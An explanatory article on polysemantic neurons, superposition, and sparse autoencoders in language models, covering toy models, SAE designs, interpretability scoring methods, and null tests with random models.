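# Polysemanticity and the faithfulness of extracted features in neural networks

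## What are polysemantic neurons, and what are extracted features meant to fix?

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, and each number is the activation of one neuron. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a new activation vector for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network computes each layer's numbers from the previous layer's.

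A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent property. Many neurons are polysemantic, so they can't be explained by finding what the inputs that activate them have in common. Since 2023, researchers have usually addressed this by computing a larger set of units, called features, from the whole activation vector instead of interpreting neurons one at a time. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs activation vectors from a few active units out of a large dictionary.

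### Neurons with several meanings

The early examples come from image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces them to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons and a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues that described neurons representing "strange mixtures of ideas". The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of the classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied this neuron with feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which ruled out the possibility that the neuron was responding to a property cats and cars share, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots.

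Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make a network's weights hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers want to read the weights as steps of an algorithm, such as "wheel plus window gives car". Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

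How common polysemantic neurons are depends on the measure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. Counting the rest as polysemantic would probably overstate the problem, since a short explanation may also fail because a neuron has one complicated meaning or no pattern at all. A commenter on the post gives the example of a unit that tracks entropy. To someone who knows little thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to two unrelated things, warmth and the mixing of gases.

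Words with two senses can also make it hard to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron active for both the "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river looks polysemantic, but it may only be responding to the word form, before later layers determine which sense applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that word form accounts for most of the polysemanticity that standard metrics count, and that actual sharing of neurons between concepts accounts for a small remainder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition than "fires on unrelated things". Two distinct concepts must each activate the neuron strongly, and changing the neuron's activation must change the model's behaviour in connection with both.

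### Features as directions

A layer with 512 neurons defines a 512-dimensional space, and every activation vector is a point in it. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a direction is any weighted combination of neurons. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction.

The idea behind feature extraction is that the properties a model represents lie along directions, which need not coincide with the neuron axes. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, if ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on are the strengths of various properties in an input x, then the activation vector is approximately

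h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

where each w is a fixed direction. A property that the model itself represents in this way is an underlying feature. How the strength ρ depends on the input can be as complicated as one likes. Only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, is a plain sum.

There are reasons to expect networks to store concepts as directions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can detect a property stored along a direction in one step. Older work on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had a direction. The weak version of the hypothesis holds that some concepts have directions, and the strong version holds that all do. Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples to treat the strong version as false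 in general, including representations spread over several interacting dimensions. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts have directions, because directions are all they can return.

There is also no agreed definition of an underlying feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, allows arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property a human can understand, excludes any properties that a model may have discovered and people have not. They used the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

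### Rotation

If properties lie along directions, neurons can be polysemantic simply because those directions do not line up with the neuron axes. For example, if the direction of one property, with strength f₁, lies on the axis of neuron A and the direction of another, with strength f₂, lies on the axis of neuron B, both neurons are monosemantic. If both directions are then turned by 45 degrees, neuron A holds 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and neuron B holds 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so each neuron responds to both properties. No information is lost, because the directions are still at right angles and the dot product of the activations with the first direction returns exactly f₁. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while the angles between feature directions do not.

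Only some parts of a network favor directions that line up with the axes. In the MLP layers of a language model (the blocks of ordinary neurons), an activation function acts on each neuron separately. The standard one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, it singles out the neuron axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such function, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

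Even in MLP layers, the tendency for features to align with individual neurons can be weak. When two properties rarely occur together, representing both with one neuron rarely causes an error, so training does little to separate them. Sometimes the computation itself involves mixing features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural solution approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both, even though the network has enough dimensions to represent the two inputs separately.

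### Superposition

Rotation is the easier case, because turning the axes back undoes it. Superposition is harder to undo because the layer represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so some of the properties' directions must overlap, and no rotation can give every property its own axis.

The smallest example stores two features in a single number. Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and store them as

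h = f₁ − f₂

The two directions, +1 and −1, overlap as much as two directions can. One decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The table compares its estimate of f₁ with the best linear estimate, p + h/2, for p = 0.01.

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of f₁, f₂ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9801 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| f₁ only | 0.0099 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51 |
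| f₂ only | 0.0099 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49 |
| both | 0.0001 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder errs only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The usual score for such a decoder is R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. It equals one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature, and that variance is p(1 − p). So

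R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The linear decoder gains nothing from rarity. Half of the variance of h comes from f₂, a linear rule cannot discard that half, and R² stays at 0.5 for every p. A researcher who tested for f₁ with a linear probe, a simple linear readout fitted to the activations, could therefore get a poor score for a feature that the number h stores almost perfectly.

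The alternative to superposition is to store only f₁ and always guess that f₂ is 0, which gives an expected squared error of p, or 0.01 here. Storing both gives an error of 2p², or 0.0002. Storing both has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and the error is much lower when features are rare.

To see whether training finds such solutions unaided, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic inputs. Each feature was zero with a set probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of feature values f to a shorter list h = Wf and then tried to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with errors weighted by each feature's importance. The columns of W are the feature directions, which could be inspected directly. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were nearly always active, represented only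 the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in the example above. At 90 percent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

The switch between arrangements was abrupt. In larger versions, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

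Representing features with overlapping directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every overlapping feature appears slightly active too. ReLU removes the negative part of this noise, and a negative bias b removes small positive amounts, provided that few features are active at once. For example, suppose three features are represented by directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is active, the ReLU decoder recovers it exactly, but if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish this from no feature being active.

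In high dimensions, the overlaps between directions can be small. The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap in a set of directions. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this limit is a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. If overlaps up to some fixed small size are tolerable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

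### How much of the polysemanticity does superposition explain?

Toy models show that superposition can happen, but the evidence for it in trained language models is weaker. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports what its authors believed to be the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Several neurons in the early layers respond to the phrase "social security", but none is dedicated to it. Each also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, and those inputs differ from neuron to neuron. When the neurons' activations are added together, the total is clearly higher for "social security" than for anything else. The model needs some scheme like this because it has far too few neurons to give every common two-word phrase its own.

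Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks. The random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron by chance, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations then keeps them there. This is called incidental polysemanticity.

Bricken and colleagues found another mechanism when they tried to prevent superposition. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose four mutually exclusive, equally common features A, B, C and D each determine the next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's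 token perfectly but must assign equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. But the polysemantic neuron's activation is identical for A and B, so no method that uses only this activation could separate them.

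Nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes in a large trained model, as Shi and colleagues state, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. The forum post's author, who set out to separate the observation from the explanation, still thinks superposition causes a substantial share of observed polysemanticity. That seems fair, because language has far more distinguishable properties than any layer has neurons, and most of them are absent from most tokens, the condition under which the toy networks began to share dimensions.

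### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can look up the feature directions in a toy model, but in a trained language model they have to estimate those directions from activation vectors alone. If there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations of directions add up to the same vector. Sparsity makes the estimation feasible, because researchers can look for a combination that rebuilds the vector with only a few active directions. Researchers working on images and signals had studied this problem for decades under the name of dictionary learning. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to language models at about the same time, motivated by superposition.

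An SAE handles one activation vector h at a time. Its encoder subtracts a fixed offset c, multiplies by a matrix E with one row per feature, adds a bias b, and applies an activation function, in the original design ReLU:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

The result z is a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds everything up:

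ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large sample of activation vectors to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the features fail to reconstruct. The other term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Ideally, the penalty would be based on the number of active features, whose average per token is called L0. But this count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) is used instead. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

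Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They preferred a single-pass encoder, similar to an MLP layer, to more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access.

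The units that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns are called extracted features. They depend on the SAE's loss and training data, and whether they correspond to underlying features of the model has to be tested. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. In the ReLU version, the L1 penalty lowers every activation, even for features that are plainly present. For a single feature of true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. BatchTopK shares this budget across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each feature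 a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each smaller one to reconstruct the activation vector on its own. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that this design was partly motivated by the tendency of broad features to split as a dictionary grows.

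A transcoder changes the target instead. An SAE takes in an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder takes in the input h of an MLP layer and tries to return that layer's output:

‖MLP(h) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparse list of features as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it imitates a step of the model's computation, while an SAE describes a state between steps. Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders to build a "replacement model", then trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. Even when a transcoder's outputs match the original layer's, it may compute them differently.

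### Three claims that need separate tests

People who use extracted features commonly assume that the features are monosemantic, faithful and unique. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single coherent property. Features are faithful if an explanation in terms of them matches what the model computes, and unique if another training run, dictionary size or method would give the same ones.

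The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units, not any of these. A unit with two meanings can help achieve such a reconstruction. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this for a formal model of the data. When two properties often occur together, even if they are statistically unrelated, rebuilding the vector with few features favours extracted features that mix them.

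The claims also don't imply one another. For example, the neurons themselves, used as a dictionary, reconstruct every activation vector exactly and preserve the model's behaviour completely, but they are polysemantic. A faithful description therefore need not be monosemantic. It also need not be unique, since in the 45-degree example the neuron axes and the rotated directions both reconstruct every vector exactly.

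A monosemantic feature can be unfaithful, because a property may be easy to read from a network that doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable one-layer networks with random weights allow a linear readout of "both A and B" for every pair of their inputs. A unit that detects one such pair has a clear meaning, but nothing in the network has to depend on it. Clear meanings also don't guarantee a unique set of features. Greenspan and colleagues describe a "scientist" feature that is replaced, in a larger dictionary, by separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Each of these four features has one coherent meaning, yet the two dictionaries contain different units.

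Uniqueness guarantees very little. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, returns the same directions on every run, apart from their signs and exact ties in variance. Those directions may mix any number of properties, and an analyst who keeps only the ones with the most variance may discard a low-variance direction that the model relies on.

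## Are extracted features more interpretable than neurons?

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because their features seemed to have clearer meanings than neurons. Comparisons published since 2023 support this, whether people or language models rate the units. But the ratings depend heavily on which examples the rater sees. They also average over many features, and in tests from 2026 the most active features in a dictionary were somewhat harder to describe than the rest.

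### Ratings by people

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can read passages that activate it, guess what they have in common, and check the guess against more passages. Bricken and colleagues turned this into a rating for their one-layer model, and one of them scored a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A unit could earn up to 14 points: 3 for the rater's confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the tokens that strongly activated the unit, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

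The difference is large, but the experiment covered only 162 units, and one of the paper's authors did all the rating. Bricken and colleagues also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features beforehand, because 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million examples and 292 were active less than once in a million. The result therefore applies to features that are active often enough to study.

### Automated scoring

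Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so most later studies use language models for both the guessing and the checking. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In this work, the GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier, most descriptions explained little of a neuron's activation, though OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

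Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed several tests that need less, mostly using yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an extracted feature is inactive on almost every token, so whether it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation. The table lists their two best-known tests, the original method, and a more recent one based on sorting.

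| Test | What the scoring model sees besides the description | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | The activation on every token |
| Detection | Several passages | Which passages activate the unit |
| Fuzzing | Several passages with some words marked | Where the marked words are the ones that activate the unit |
| Ranking | Three passages | Their order by activation strength |

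One example from Paulo and colleagues is a feature for the "tight end", a position in American football. In detection, the scoring model picks out the sentences that mention tight ends, and in fuzzing it must also identify when the wrong words are marked. A description that captures only the general topic of a passage can pass detection but fail fuzzing. A feature for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, whose description began "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57.

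Detection has since become a common choice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, where the score is the fraction of held-out passages that the scoring model classifies correctly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested each neuron on ten passages that activated it and ten that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.866 in a model designed to have only a few active at once. That was 43 percent higher than in an ordinary model with the same loss, whose neurons therefore averaged about 0.61.

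A low score does not always mean that a unit has no clear role. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It scored only 0.6 on detection because the passages that activate it share no simple property except what is likely to come next.

### Which examples the rater sees

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when a researcher examines only the passages that activate them most strongly. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. Bricken and colleagues saw it as a weakness of their own earlier work.

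*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that has two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Suppose Socrates produces activations near 10 and Los Angeles near 4. The twenty strongest examples will then all be about Socrates, and a language model shown only these will describe the feature as "mentions of Socrates".

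Testing on random text will rarely reveal the mistake. A sample of 1,000 random tokens contains 0.1 active tokens on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. In a sample with no active tokens, the Socrates description makes no errors, but neither would a description of any other subject absent from the sample. An evaluator would need about 100,000 random tokens to expect ten active ones. Early studies usually tested descriptions on a mixture of top examples and random text. That does not help here, because the top examples are all about Socrates and the random text almost never includes Los Angeles.

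High scores on this kind of test can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6 percent of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. Even for these neurons, the descriptions were "far from faithful" as predictions of when the neuron is active.

Graded sampling fixes this by taking examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. For the feature above, Los Angeles would appear in the intervals around 4, where the Socrates description fails.

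The size of this drop in score depends on the mixture of examples. Suppose the two triggers are equally common, and an evaluator tests the Socrates description on ten silent passages and ten active ones drawn at random. About five of the active passages will be about Los Angeles, so the description will get 15 of 20 right and score 0.75. If the evaluator samples active passages in proportion to their activation strength, as *Sparse Transformer* did, only 4/14 of them will be about Los Angeles, and the expected score rises to about 0.86. A description can therefore score far above chance while leaving out a feature's second meaning.

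If one activation reaches 100 and nearly all the others are below 5, dividing the range into ten equal intervals puts almost every example in the lowest one. Zhang and Wang's ranking test avoids this problem by dividing examples into low, medium and high groups by rank. The scoring model sees one example from each group and has to sort the three using only the description. Zhang and Wang checked the test by writing correct descriptions of 80 synthetic features, along with false ones that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, and on a test with equal intervals for 67. On yes-or-no tests it scored higher for at most 22, because both descriptions predict activity in the same places.

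Even with graded sampling, a feature with two meanings can score well. Automated scores measure whether a short text can predict when a unit is active, and that text can list several things. A language model shown both triggers can write "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" and predict the activations perfectly. A similar case appears in the experiments of Huben and colleagues, where GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the number 5 and, at moderate to low strength, to personal names and some nouns. That feature scored 0.57, the highest of the five listed as examples.

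The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that top examples give concise descriptions that miss much of what activates the feature, while examples from the whole range can give descriptions too broad to be useful.

### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues supplemented their human rating with automated tests. The language model Claude wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples, then used it to predict activations on about 60 others, half of them from across the activation range. Features scored clearly higher than neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is useful evidence because the SAE is trained without using the activations'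 effect on the model's output. If the features only described patterns in the input, there would be no reason to expect their descriptions to predict that effect.

Huben and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They compared SAE features with the individual coordinates, with random directions, and with the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (which finds directions where the data are least like a bell curve). They scored 150 units of each kind. SAE features scored much higher than the rest in the early layers, but in layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Huben and colleagues suggested that features in late layers may be easier to explain by their effects on the output, which were not part of the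 test.

The coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, as one would expect in the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. It is therefore less impressive for extracted features to beat them than to beat MLP neurons, as Bricken and colleagues' features did. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The five features that Huben and colleagues listed, taken in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31.

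It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They first checked that the features were not just copies of neurons in earlier layers. For 82 percent of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no earlier neuron's activations correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. They then inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score 100 of each for interpretability, and again the features were significantly easier to interpret on average.

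Templeton and colleagues also examined how a feature's meaning changes with its activation strength. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four features with straightforward meanings, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Examples that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

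That could mean that the feature is slightly polysemantic, but activation strength may instead reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or how close a passage is to a typical example. Interference from overlapping features could also produce weak activations, or the description could be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is reasonable for explaining a model's typical output, but less so for a monitor that must raise an alarm whenever a feature is active at all.

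Another objection is that sparse units may be easier to describe only because they are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues addressed this by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the others to zero. SAE features were still much more interpretable than these sparsified neurons, so sparsity alone does not explain their advantage. However, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

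### Separating known concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did without written descriptions. They used text that already had labels, such as news stories marked as world, sports, business or science, and asked how differently a unit behaves under each label. For k labels, let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of the unit's activations under each one, and let M be their average. The unit's separability score is

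√( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k )

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically under every label and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Intermediate values are higher than one might expect. Suppose there are two labels, and the unit's activation is low or medium with equal probability under one and medium or high with equal probability under the other. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and their average has 1.5 bits, so the score is √0.5, or about 0.71, even though half of the activations under each label are at the shared medium level.

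The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and for two SAEs trained on it.

| Labels | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

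The "neurons" here are coordinates of the model's hidden state. The SAEs score higher than these neurons on all five sets of labels, and the larger SAE scores highest.

Separability, however, is not quite the same as monosemanticity. A unit that is weakly active for nouns and strongly active for verbs can score close to 1, although it responds to both. A unit that responds to both chess and football can also score close to 1, because both are sports. A feature for the word "the" would score near 0 on news topics, although its meaning is clear. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall under a single label. This may favor SAEs, because a feature that is active only a few times can easily meet that condition by chance.

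By a simpler count, labels still share some SAE features. For each label, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation and measured the overlap between the lists. For the four parts of speech, about 38 percent of the listed neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18 percent of the listed features in the smaller SAE.

They also tested whether better separation helps remove a concept from the model. A good removal lowers accuracy on the target label and leaves the others alone, so they subtracted the average accuracy loss on the other labels from the loss on the target. Their own method weakens each activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept. On news topics, the difference was 0.35 with neurons and 0.60 with the larger SAE, and the method did better with SAEs in 38 of 40 comparisons overall. Across both models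 and all their SAEs, the separability score had a correlation of 0.77 with the average success of such partial methods.

Setting highly active units to zero, a cruder method, worked better with SAEs in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech, zeroing SAE features harmed the other labels as much as the target, a difference of 0. Zeroing should have worked well if each highly active feature belonged to one part of speech, so the most active features are apparently the ones that different concepts still share.

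### The most active features

Zhang and Wang studied this imbalance directly. They first set out five criteria that a dictionary should meet to serve as a vocabulary for explaining a model. Each feature should stand for one concept, and no two features should stand for the same one. The dictionary should cover every concept and contain no features that are never active, and only a few features should be active on any input. Dictionary size limits how far these criteria can be met together. If there are fewer features than concepts, some concepts must be missing or share a feature, and if there are more, some features must be duplicates or never be active.

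Most evaluations take a plain average over features, which gives a feature that is almost never active the same weight as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

dominance of feature i = average of zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation, and more than 30 percent in some dictionaries. Activation tended to be less evenly distributed across features in sparser SAEs. A stricter limit on active features may therefore concentrate activity in a few features without giving them clearer meanings.

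Zhang and Wang then applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. Guessing gives the right order of three examples one time in six. For the most dominant quarter of features, the scoring model got the order right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the other three quarters. The gap was widest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 percentage points, and was 1.1 points for standard ReLU SAEs. Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly) and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. The overall gap persisted when they allowed longer descriptions, compared features that were active equally often, and changed which language models did the describing and scoring.

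Zhang and Wang conclude that dominant features are "functionally polysemantic". A gap of 2.3 points is limited evidence for this, since a broad feature with one meaning can also be hard to describe. Dominance is also measured as a share of the SAE's activation, and a feature with a large share need not have a large effect on the model's output. The scores themselves are at least as informative as the gap between them. In the earlier example, if Los Angeles passages fill the medium group, someone who knows only about Socrates can identify the high example but has to guess the order of the other two, which gives an accuracy of 50 percent. Accuracies in the low sixties could therefore leave much of the features' behaviour undescribed in both groups.

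Part of the problem may come from massive activations, a few extremely large values that sometimes appear in a language model's activation vectors. An SAE has to devote features to reconstructing them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which the single direction of greatest variance bypasses the dictionary. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to score passages. The reported score is the probability that a random passage that activates the feature ranks above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. In Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the average score for the 100 most important features from 0.551 to 0.732. When the two language models swapped roles, it raised the average only from 0.669 to 0.743. The swap alone raised the ordinary SAE's score by 0.118, so comparisons between studies that use different scoring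 models mean little.

Dominant features are also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Redundant features can be active in different places. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", and the cosine between their directions is 0.74. In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same next token, by 0.56 and 0.61. They call this feature sharding. Each feature could receive a clear description and a good interpretability score,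 but a researcher who relied on those descriptions would mistake two similar contributions to the model's computation for different ones.

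## Would random or untrained components score just as well?

An interpretability score of 0.9 means little until one knows what score a method would get with nothing to discover. To find out, researchers run a null test, in which they replace one learned part of the procedure with a random one, keep everything else the same, and score the result again. If the score barely changes, the original score is not evidence that the learned part captured any structure.

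Researchers can randomize either the language model or the SAE. Randomizing the language model shows whether an SAE can score well when there are no learned concepts to find. Keeping the SAE's directions random shows whether it can score well without learning the directions of any concepts a trained language model may contain.

### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, while others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test.

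For the largest model, the scores from trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to about chance, so the scoring procedure can produce low scores.

This control suggests where the random models' scores come from. Even in a random model, the word "bridge" always enters as the same vector, and later layers carry that regularity forward. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

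Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions change, not the strengths, so there is still a direction for "bridge". Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers preserve this kind of structure or even add to it. An SAE can then find the direction, and "the word bridge" correctly describes the resulting feature. The score accurately reflects how well the description fits the feature, but it doesn't measure what the language model learned.

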